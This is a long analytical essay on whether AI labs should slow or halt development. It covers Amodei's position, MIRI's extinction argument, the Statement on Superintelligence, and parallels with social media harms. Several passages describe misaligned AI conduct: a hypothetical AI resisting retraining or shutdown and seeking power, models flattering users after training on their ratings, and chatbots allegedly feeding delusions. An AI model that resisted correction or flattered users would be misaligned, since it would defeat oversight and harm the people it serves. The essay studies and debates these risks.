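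Amodei argues that a slowdown would be useful now because researchers have better models to study. His case that it would be possible relies on cooperation between labs and on keeping advanced chips from China. He had already accepted a limited version of this in January, when he wrote that chip controls could give democracies a lead of a few years and that they could "spend" some of it on building AI more carefully. His view has changed most on how much slowing is necessary.

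Amodei's answer to the people who wanted a pause in 2023 is only partly convincing. A pause could have given governments time to write laws as well as giving researchers time to study models. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the latest steps are at least a year behind the technology. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He could also argue that if governments will accept only a short slowdown, they should save it for when researchers can learn the most. But a few more years of warning would have made it easier to prepare for that moment.

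Critics also accuse Anthropic of asking for more proof of danger than it once did. In 2023 the company wrote that it should assume alignment might be nearly impossible until it had enough evidence to rule that out. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Harlan Stewart, whose criticism thezvi quotes, said this reversed the burden of proof. The Hugging Face attack gave Amodei some of the evidence he had asked for, but waiting for an incident is risky if the first serious one could be catastrophic.

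### Why he still rejects a pause

Amodei opposes a pause for two reasons besides his worry about authoritarian states. He does not want to lose the benefits of AI, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

His concern about authoritarian states depends on the first premise, that someone else will build it. It is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but it would not apply to a pause that every country joined and could verify. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on those terms. The September plan sets out four levels of cooperation with China, the last of which is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

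The belief that developers can build AI safely matters more, because if it is wrong, neither the benefits nor a lead over China would be worth much. thezvi says Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why he expects Anthropic to notice in time if he is wrong. This is a serious problem because Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that an impossible alignment problem could look like an easy one until very powerful systems existed. A lab that planned to stop when it saw clear evidence might then see it too late.

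### Every lab can believe it is the careful one

The three premises don't identify which developer is careful. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each group could accept the argument, sincerely believe it was the careful developer, and add another lab to the race. OpenAI's pledge to help a careful rival does not solve the problem, because OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

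Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but does not think good intentions are a reason to trust Anthropic. The company was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit it.

The best reply to doubts about a lab's motives is that people can judge the lab by its conduct. They can compare what each lab tests and publishes, how it responds when something goes wrong, and whether it gives up money to avoid a risk. Evaluators embedded in the labs could check what outsiders cannot see. And if everyone who doubted their own motives stayed out of the field, the people with the fewest doubts would build AI instead.

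Amodei points out that banks already have supervisors who work alongside their employees. Karpf responds that those supervisors are there only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

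Amodei accepts much of this. In September he asked governments to require other frontier labs to admit evaluators. In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A legal requirement would answer Karpf's point about enforcement, and a government could also pay the evaluators. Until there is such a requirement, the labs can decide how much their evaluators see.

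## The case for stopping until AI can be controlled

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think every lab working towards superintelligence should stop now, because nobody knows how to control it and the first serious failure could kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for about two decades, and Soares is its president.

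Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, humanity will go extinct. *The Problem*, published online by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes much the same case. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

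### Why superintelligence might be fatal

The argument starts from the claim that AI will keep improving after it reaches human ability. In about a year, computers went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one. MIRI expects something similar in science and military planning, partly because AI can help improve itself. The comparison assumes that other work is enough like Go. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the winner is always clear, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but there too a computer can check the answer.

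MIRI then argues that any system able to carry out long, difficult tasks will behave as if it has goals. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which doesn't need feelings about winning to switch plans when an opponent blocks one, and which always plays to win. An AI that ran a research programme for months would need similar persistence to get past unexpected obstacles. This argument assumes that the AI would keep pursuing a result whatever people told it later, whereas a good employee is persistent but still stops when the boss cancels the project.

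Developers cannot write the right goal directly into a model. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can yet read those numbers reliably enough to tell what goals the model has. The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". In the chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*, MIRI argues that training would not remove the wrong goals because it acts on behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour.

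MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat instead of a desire for good nutrition. The taste served them well until they invented junk food. In the same way, a model trained to help people might end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness during training. The argument depends on training being enough like evolution, and MIRI accepts that training is much less random. Developers can also test a model and change how they train it, although a model may give all the right answers on an ethics test without having the values the test is meant to measure.

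If a capable system had the wrong goal, its developers would want to retrain it or switch it off. But a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal, so it would have a reason to resist even without a survival instinct. It would also have a reason to seek money, computers and influence, which help with almost any goal. In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this the problem of power-seeking and note that the conclusion holds only "under certain assumptions". One is that developers have failed to train the system to accept correction even when correction gets in the way of its task. The argument also assumes that the system is capable enough to succeed.

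MIRI thinks resistance would be fatal because people need land, energy and materials that a superintelligence could use for something else. MIRI (2024) compares humanity to crabgrass that builders destroy, without hating it, to make a car park. *The Problem* (2025) adds that not knowing what a superintelligence would aim for should comfort nobody, because most possible goals are incompatible with human life. But instead of picking goals at random, developers train models on human writing and reward them for helping people, which might leave a system with at least some concern for human survival. The argument depends on that concern being almost absent or taking a form people would not survive.

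The last step in the argument is that there may be no second try. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail, but nobody would be left to learn from a failed superintelligence. MIRI thinks tests on weaker systems will not help enough, because a system that cannot yet take over has good reason to behave. Testing it would be like judging whether someone will abuse real power by watching them play a board game in which they have power and know they are being watched.

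*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example of how badly experts can misjudge something they have never built before. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would play no part in the reaction. Eight years earlier, physicists had calculated whether such an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately their answer was correct.

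This step assumes a fairly sharp break between systems too weak to do lasting harm and systems too strong to stop. If AI improves gradually, some system in between might fail badly without killing everyone, and researchers could learn from the failure. The Hugging Face attack may have been a failure of this kind. MIRI worries that a fix that works on such a system would not work on a much stronger one.

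The argument depends on all six claims. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would put the chance of extinction at about 26%. That is far below MIRI's estimate, but no regulator would approve a drug or an aircraft with close to that chance of killing its users.

### A risk that nobody agreed to take

The argument from consent applies even if AI has only a modest chance of killing everyone, because the labs would still be putting billions of people at risk without asking them, however careful the labs try to be. Bostrom compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but surgeons ask for the patient's consent first. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction within 20 years, in a remark quoted by MIRI. Anyone who accepts an estimate like that can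 want a halt without believing that superintelligence is bound to be fatal.

The best-known expression of this view is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The institute had organised a call for a temporary pause in 2023, but a signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this time the demand was for a global ban.

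The ban would not affect most of today's AI. A hospital, for example, could still use AI to read mammograms. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced the Statement, says that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. The organisers objected to companies pursuing dangerous technology without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

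Because the Statement sets both conditions, scientists could not lift the ban by themselves. Even if they agreed that people could control superintelligence, the public might still reject it because of economic upheaval or the threat to civil liberties. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists both among the risks named in the Statement.

Control might not make superintelligence safe, either. Nielsen takes the danger of rogue AI seriously, but he worries most that superintelligence would discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly could still find one. A deep understanding of how viruses spread, for example, helps people design pandemics as well as gene therapies. Developers who had solved alignment would therefore have met only part of the first condition.

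The signatories disagree about much else. They include Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The list is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but weaker evidence of support for any particular ban, since signing a short statement doesn't commit anyone to the details.

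Polling suggests that many other people agree. In a survey quoted in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The Statement does not define "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in, or say who would decide that the world had reached them. Broad consensus cannot mean unanimity, because some people would object to almost any new technology. People who die of diseases that AI might have cured have not consented to a delay. Supporters of a ban can reply that societies often let elected governments decide which risks are acceptable, and that a government can reverse a delay but not an extinction. But everyone would share the risk, and one country's government could hardly consent for the rest of the world.

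### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

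Coxon, who had been helping to build AI models, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons in posts quoted at length by Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He made the argument from consent when he called this a "hubristic gamble" that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

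He was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. According to Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he was optimistic that the labs could coordinate and thought the Hugging Face attack might make American labs more willing to agree to slow down. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said preventing one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

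Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He left with no shares in the company because employees have to stay six months to receive them, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. So he had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful Anthropic's models were. His resignation is useful evidence of what researchers at the two labs believe, but he revealed no specific wrongdoing.

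The most important response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Hubinger is responsible for this work. His 10% figure is a personal judgment about a risk nobody can reliably measure, but he is much better placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan.

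### Whether careful labs make the race look respectable

Some people who want a halt think careful labs make things worse by lending respectability to a reckless project. If the lab best known for caution says stopping is impossible, politicians can dismiss anyone who calls for a halt as an extremist. Talented researchers who have doubts about the race can also join that lab with a clearer conscience.

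thezvi came close to making this charge in his critique of Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to take a path likely to kill everyone, and that "the responsible one" was offering at most "a slight moderation". He also complained that Amodei used the mild term "autonomy risks" for the possibility that AI would take over.

Amodei and thezvi disagree about why earlier warnings failed. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" had talked about AI in the language of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and that this made a backlash inevitable. He advised people to avoid such "doomerism". thezvi called this a slur and blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. thezvi also thinks that if people who fear extinction are too restrained,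 nobody will hear them.

Anthropic's reputation for caution can also help people who want a halt. Coxon's warning and Hubinger's reply drew attention partly because both men had worked there. Amodei has moved closer to supporting a halt since January. In September he wrote that the industry must slow down, which goes further than the "slight moderation" thezvi complained about but is still far short of stopping.

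### Amodei's replies

Amodei thinks people who argue that doom is certain are much too confident about how trained systems will behave. In the January essay, without naming Yudkowsky or Soares, he wrote that people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He had learned from more than a decade of working with AI that tidy theories about these systems often turn out to be wrong.

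Amodei's main example is the idea that a model will pursue a single narrow goal at any cost. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and that later training seems to bring out one or more of the characters this produces. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it need not work out for itself that seizing power would help. Amodei still considers misalignment a real danger. A model might, for instance, copy the rebellious machines in science fiction or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. But he does not think anyone can show from first principles that disaster is inevitable, or even probable.

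thezvi calls this a straw man. Power is useful for any goal that it does not directly contradict, he argues, so it makes no difference whether a system has one goal or many. Yudkowsky has made the same point about his well-known example of an AI that wants only paperclips. He chose a single goal because it was easier to explain, and he expects an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things to be just as dangerous.

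This answers Amodei's point about the number of goals better than his point about how models pursue them. A model asked to write software might be able to work out that taking over more computers would help, and still just write the software because it was trained to work that way. thezvi expects these habits to fall away as systems become more capable. Amodei distrusts such predictions about how training will affect future models, but his hope that good habits will last is also a prediction. Experiments on today's models cannot settle which of them is right about much stronger ones.

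Much depends on who has the burden of proof. Amodei asks the pessimists for proof of danger, while the Statement asks developers for evidence of safety before they build. The second demand is more reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible. Amodei could be right that developers can build AI safely even if, as Hubinger says, Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it. People who want a halt think the labs should learn how to build it safely before they continue.

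Amodei also replies that a halt is infeasible because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. Even if he is right, building superintelligence would be no safer. Humanity could face two bad options, and would have to compare the chance of arranging a halt with the chance of surviving without one.

He may also be too pessimistic about China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If so, treating a halt as hopeless could make it harder to achieve.

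Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a plan that takes the worry about China seriously. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

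Lifland thinks Amodei's proposals would gain too little time. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei suggested for each new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small, as Amodei hopes to do, would take many years.

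## What the harms of social media suggest about AI companies

Many people distrust AI companies because they remember what happened with social media. The companies behind Facebook, Instagram and YouTube set out to connect people and give them a voice, and to a large extent they did. But they tuned their products to hold people's attention, which was easy to measure and which advertisers paid for. The harms became visible only after the products had spread across the world, and lawmakers took years to respond. Like those companies, AI companies have good intentions, but they also have impatient investors and close rivals.

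The best-known version of this argument is a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology and worked on the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software was already predicting which video would keep each person scrolling. They blamed it for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy. They said that nobody had intended these harms and that engineers were only trying to maximise engagement, the time and attention that people give a product.

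They thought the deeper cause was competition. A platform that stopped chasing attention would have lost its users to one that carried on, so no single company could end the race. They expected chatbots to start a "race to intimacy", in which companies compete to offer the companion people confide in most. Snapchat had just added a chatbot, and Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old girl going away with a man 18 years older. In the messages he showed the audience, the chatbot replied enthusiastically and offered romantic advice.

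Harris and Raskin wanted companies to slow the release of new models to the public, but they did not ask anyone to stop AI research. They also wanted companies to show that a model was safe before putting it into products, as makers of drugs and aircraft have to. They wanted both changes before AI became "entangled" with schools, elections and the economy, as social media had.

Sam Altman accepts part of the comparison. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI". He wrote that their algorithms clearly understand what people want in the short term, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what they want in the long term.

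### How a feed departs from what people want

A social media company can observe clicks, comments and viewing time, but not whether someone is glad, a week later, to have spent an evening on its app. So engineers train a model on past behaviour to predict how a user will respond to each new post, combine the predictions into a score, and show the highest-scoring posts first.

Suppose a social media feed ranks posts by how users are likely to react, counting a like as one point and a comment as five. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 2% chance of commenting on it, so the photograph scores 0.30. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's insulting political post and an 8% chance of writing an angry reply, so that post scores 0.45 and appears first. The user might well say the next day that the photograph was more worth seeing.

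The weights in this example are invented, but Facebook made a similar choice. In 2017, it began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in 2021. It later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

The gap can grow over time. When the user replies to the insult, the feed counts the reply as a success and finds more posts like the insult. People who post learn what attracts attention and write more of it. Engineers test changes to the feed on small groups of users, and if they keep whichever version people use most, hundreds of small changes can together widen the gap. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on part of this process, in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement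 made audiences more polarised and led them to read more extreme content.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about posts that the platform's algorithm had picked for them and about the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection had more posts that were angry and hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

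However, people's stated wishes are not always a better guide than their choices. The technology newsletter jasmi.news points out that people claim to want to escape their echo chambers but recoil from posts by the other side, and that most prefer personalised advertisements to generic ones. A feed that followed only its users' stated wishes might be full of worthy posts that nobody reads.

Altman's word "misaligned" could also describe either a system that doesn't do what its developers intend or one that fails its users. The feeds raised engagement, as their developers intended, but failed users, whose interests differed from the company's. Better alignment research could help a lab make a model do what the lab intends, but it would not stop the lab from choosing the wrong goals.

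### How much harm the platforms did

The most direct way to measure a platform's effect is to pay some people to leave it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with about 1,700 American Facebook users in the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. People who left reported being slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being. Their views on policy also became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

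*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election with a sample about 20 times as large. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying away for one week, so that everyone knew they were in a study about leaving. Afterwards the researchers asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

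Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had examined. For comparison, they cite a review in which the average psychological treatment improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

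These effects are much too small to support the sweeping claims in *The A.I. Dilemma*, but they do not show that social media is harmless. An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If leaving Instagram improved the mood of one user in fifty by two standard deviations and did nothing for anyone else, the average improvement would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found. On a platform with a billion users, one in fifty is 20 million people. The study also excluded everyone under 18, the group that parents and prosecutors worry about most. A further analysis suggested that women under 25 gained the most from leaving Instagram, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

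People who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps on their phones, and people who left Facebook moved most of it. The experiment therefore compared one app with another more than it compared life with and without a phone. It also could not measure what would happen if everybody left together, and a teenager who gives up Instagram alone may miss what her friends are saying.

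Allcott and colleagues describe earlier research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that comes closer to measuring an effect on a whole community. It found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so an algorithm that ranked posts cannot have caused this. Comparing oneself with others may do harm regardless of how a company orders posts.

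Some of Meta's researchers worked on the 2020 study, which gave the team access to company data that outsiders rarely see. The independent academics took no pay and had final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

The same collaboration tested whether feeds change political attitudes, and published its main results in 2023. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. In another experiment, Nyhan and colleagues cut what more than 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which had no measurable effect on polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), which reviews such experiments, notes that removing reshared posts did not reduce polarised opinions either.

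Three months may be too short to change opinions that people have formed over decades, especially when their friends are still using the ordinary feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ordinary feed in the comparison may therefore have been better than usual, which would make the alternatives look less useful.

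Newer experiments have found effects by making more specific changes to feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of about 1,250 users of X during the 2024 election campaign, without needing the platform's permission. They moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up in some users' feeds and down in others'. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 adults and found that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. This suggests that platforms could have made their feeds less divisive and lost little by doing so.

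Together, the experiments support the claims that engagement is a poor measure of what users want and that a feed's design can make people somewhat more hostile. They give little support to the idea that feeds alone broke democracy. The lesson for AI may depend more on how social media companies behaved once they had reason to suspect harm than on the size of the average effect.

### What happened in court

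Juries began to examine that behaviour in 2026. In the first case to reach trial in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that using YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine had addicted her and worsened her depression. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, it also found that the companies knew their products could harm minors and failed to give adequate warning. The jury awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta's 70% share was $4.2 million, equal to about 11 minutes of its average revenue in 2025.

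The verdict is weaker evidence about what caused Kaley's harm than the headlines implied. Her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor", according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media, and that she had watched its endless short videos for an average of only one minute a day. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

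The jurors also had to ignore what the posts and videos contained. Section 230, part of an American law from 1996, protects internet companies from liability for material that other people post. Kaley's lawyers got around it by suing over features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws that protect children. In August, a court ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Kantra (2026). Much more money was at stake in a joint case by 29 states that went to trial in California the same month. The states alleged that Meta had designed features to addict children, hidden the danger and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety. Meta settled about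 a week into the trial, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify.

The settlement covers nearly every state and is worth up to $17 billion over ten years, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to make, subject to the court's approval. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. They could choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, and they would no longer see how many likes a post had. An independent auditor would check whether Meta complied and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

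The deal's conditions support what Harris and Raskin said about races, because Meta was willing to give up some of its young users' attention but much less willing to let its rivals have it. Meta's daily limit for teenagers would fall from two hours to one only if other platforms accepted similar terms. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that about 30% of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying as much as Meta would release.

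Most later cases have ended without a verdict. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the next plaintiff, who then dropped the remaining claims against Meta. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements compensate people, but they keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out. Whether the platforms caused a general crisis in young people's mental health is still a question for researchers.

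The timing is clearer. Facebook began in 2004, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenage girls, and states sued the company in 2023. Teenagers got a court-backed promise of time limits only in 2026.

### Whether chatbots repeat the pattern

A chatbot can hold people's attention by agreeing with them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and people soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

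The company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes much the same mistake the platforms made. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Altman published his remark about misaligned feeds roughly six weeks after the withdrawal.

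According to jasmi.news, a flattering AI was inevitable, because most people choose a friend who takes their side, and "psychological dependence" and "user retention" can describe the same thing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested part of this idea and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering model or one that agreed less readily. The flattered group became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers more highly, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

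This is good evidence that the incentive exists. A company that trained its models on users' ratings, or kept whichever version people came back to most, would tend to produce a model that flatters them unless it corrected for this. But the experiments measured intentions after short conversations, and do not show that flattery damages people's relationships over months or years.

The evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness might have led to heavy use instead of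 the other way round. To find out, researchers would need to pay heavy users to stop, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook.

Advertising could bring chatbots closer to the business model of social media. Altman called advertisements a last resort in 2024, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label them, to keep them from influencing answers, and not to optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. Anthropic responded by promising to keep advertisements out of Claude. OpenAI's promises address the right danger, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is keeping them. The promises would also be hardest to keep if advertising supplied much of the company's revenue.

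The harms alleged in court are much more serious than flattery. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other lawsuits. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on common rules. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

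Some of the earliest lawsuits concerned Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to one of them. A federal judge let most of her case proceed in May 2025, and the company later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy. Futurism's report mentioned the lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but they may not have caused the bankruptcy.

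The bankruptcy also raised the question of what happens to private conversations when a company fails. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. A buyer has since won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the buyer will also get users' data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

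### Where AI differs from social media

Subscriptions give AI companies a healthier incentive than advertising gives social networks. Someone who pays $20 a month pays the same for ten questions as for a thousand, and every answer uses the company's computing power. Many customers are also businesses, which have little reason to want a programming tool that flatters their engineers but breaks their software. And an AI agent that does a task while its user is away does not need to hold anyone's attention.

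But a subscription company still needs customers to renew, and those who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel. Agents may also create new conflicts of interest. A person who asks an agent to book a hotel sees only the hotel it picks, so a payment from the hotel could influence the choice more effectively than an advertisement in a feed.

AI companies have had much earlier warning than social media companies did. Altman and Amodei were writing about the dangers of AI before their companies had products to sell, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days of releasing it. Flattery was easy to notice, though, because users could post the most absurd examples online. A slow rise in dependence among a small share of users would look like commercial success to the company and would be almost invisible to everyone else. A warning may also achieve little by itself. OpenAI's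 testers had sensed a problem with the flattering model, but the company trusted its measurements instead and released it. Cases in which labs kept or broke safety promises under commercial pressure are better evidence of how they will behave as the stakes rise.

Governments are also acting sooner against AI companies than they did against social media companies. The states' joint case against Meta came 19 years after Facebook began, while Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT launched. Axios reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 230 may protect AI companies less than social media companies, because chatbots write their own answers instead of passing on other people's posts, but the courts have not settled the question.

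Meta's auditor resembles the embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI labs. But the auditor would work under a court order that the states won by suing, whereas the labs have so far admitted evaluators on their own terms. People who think AI companies should not write their own rules can reasonably point to Meta, which agreed to its strictest limits in the middle of a trial.

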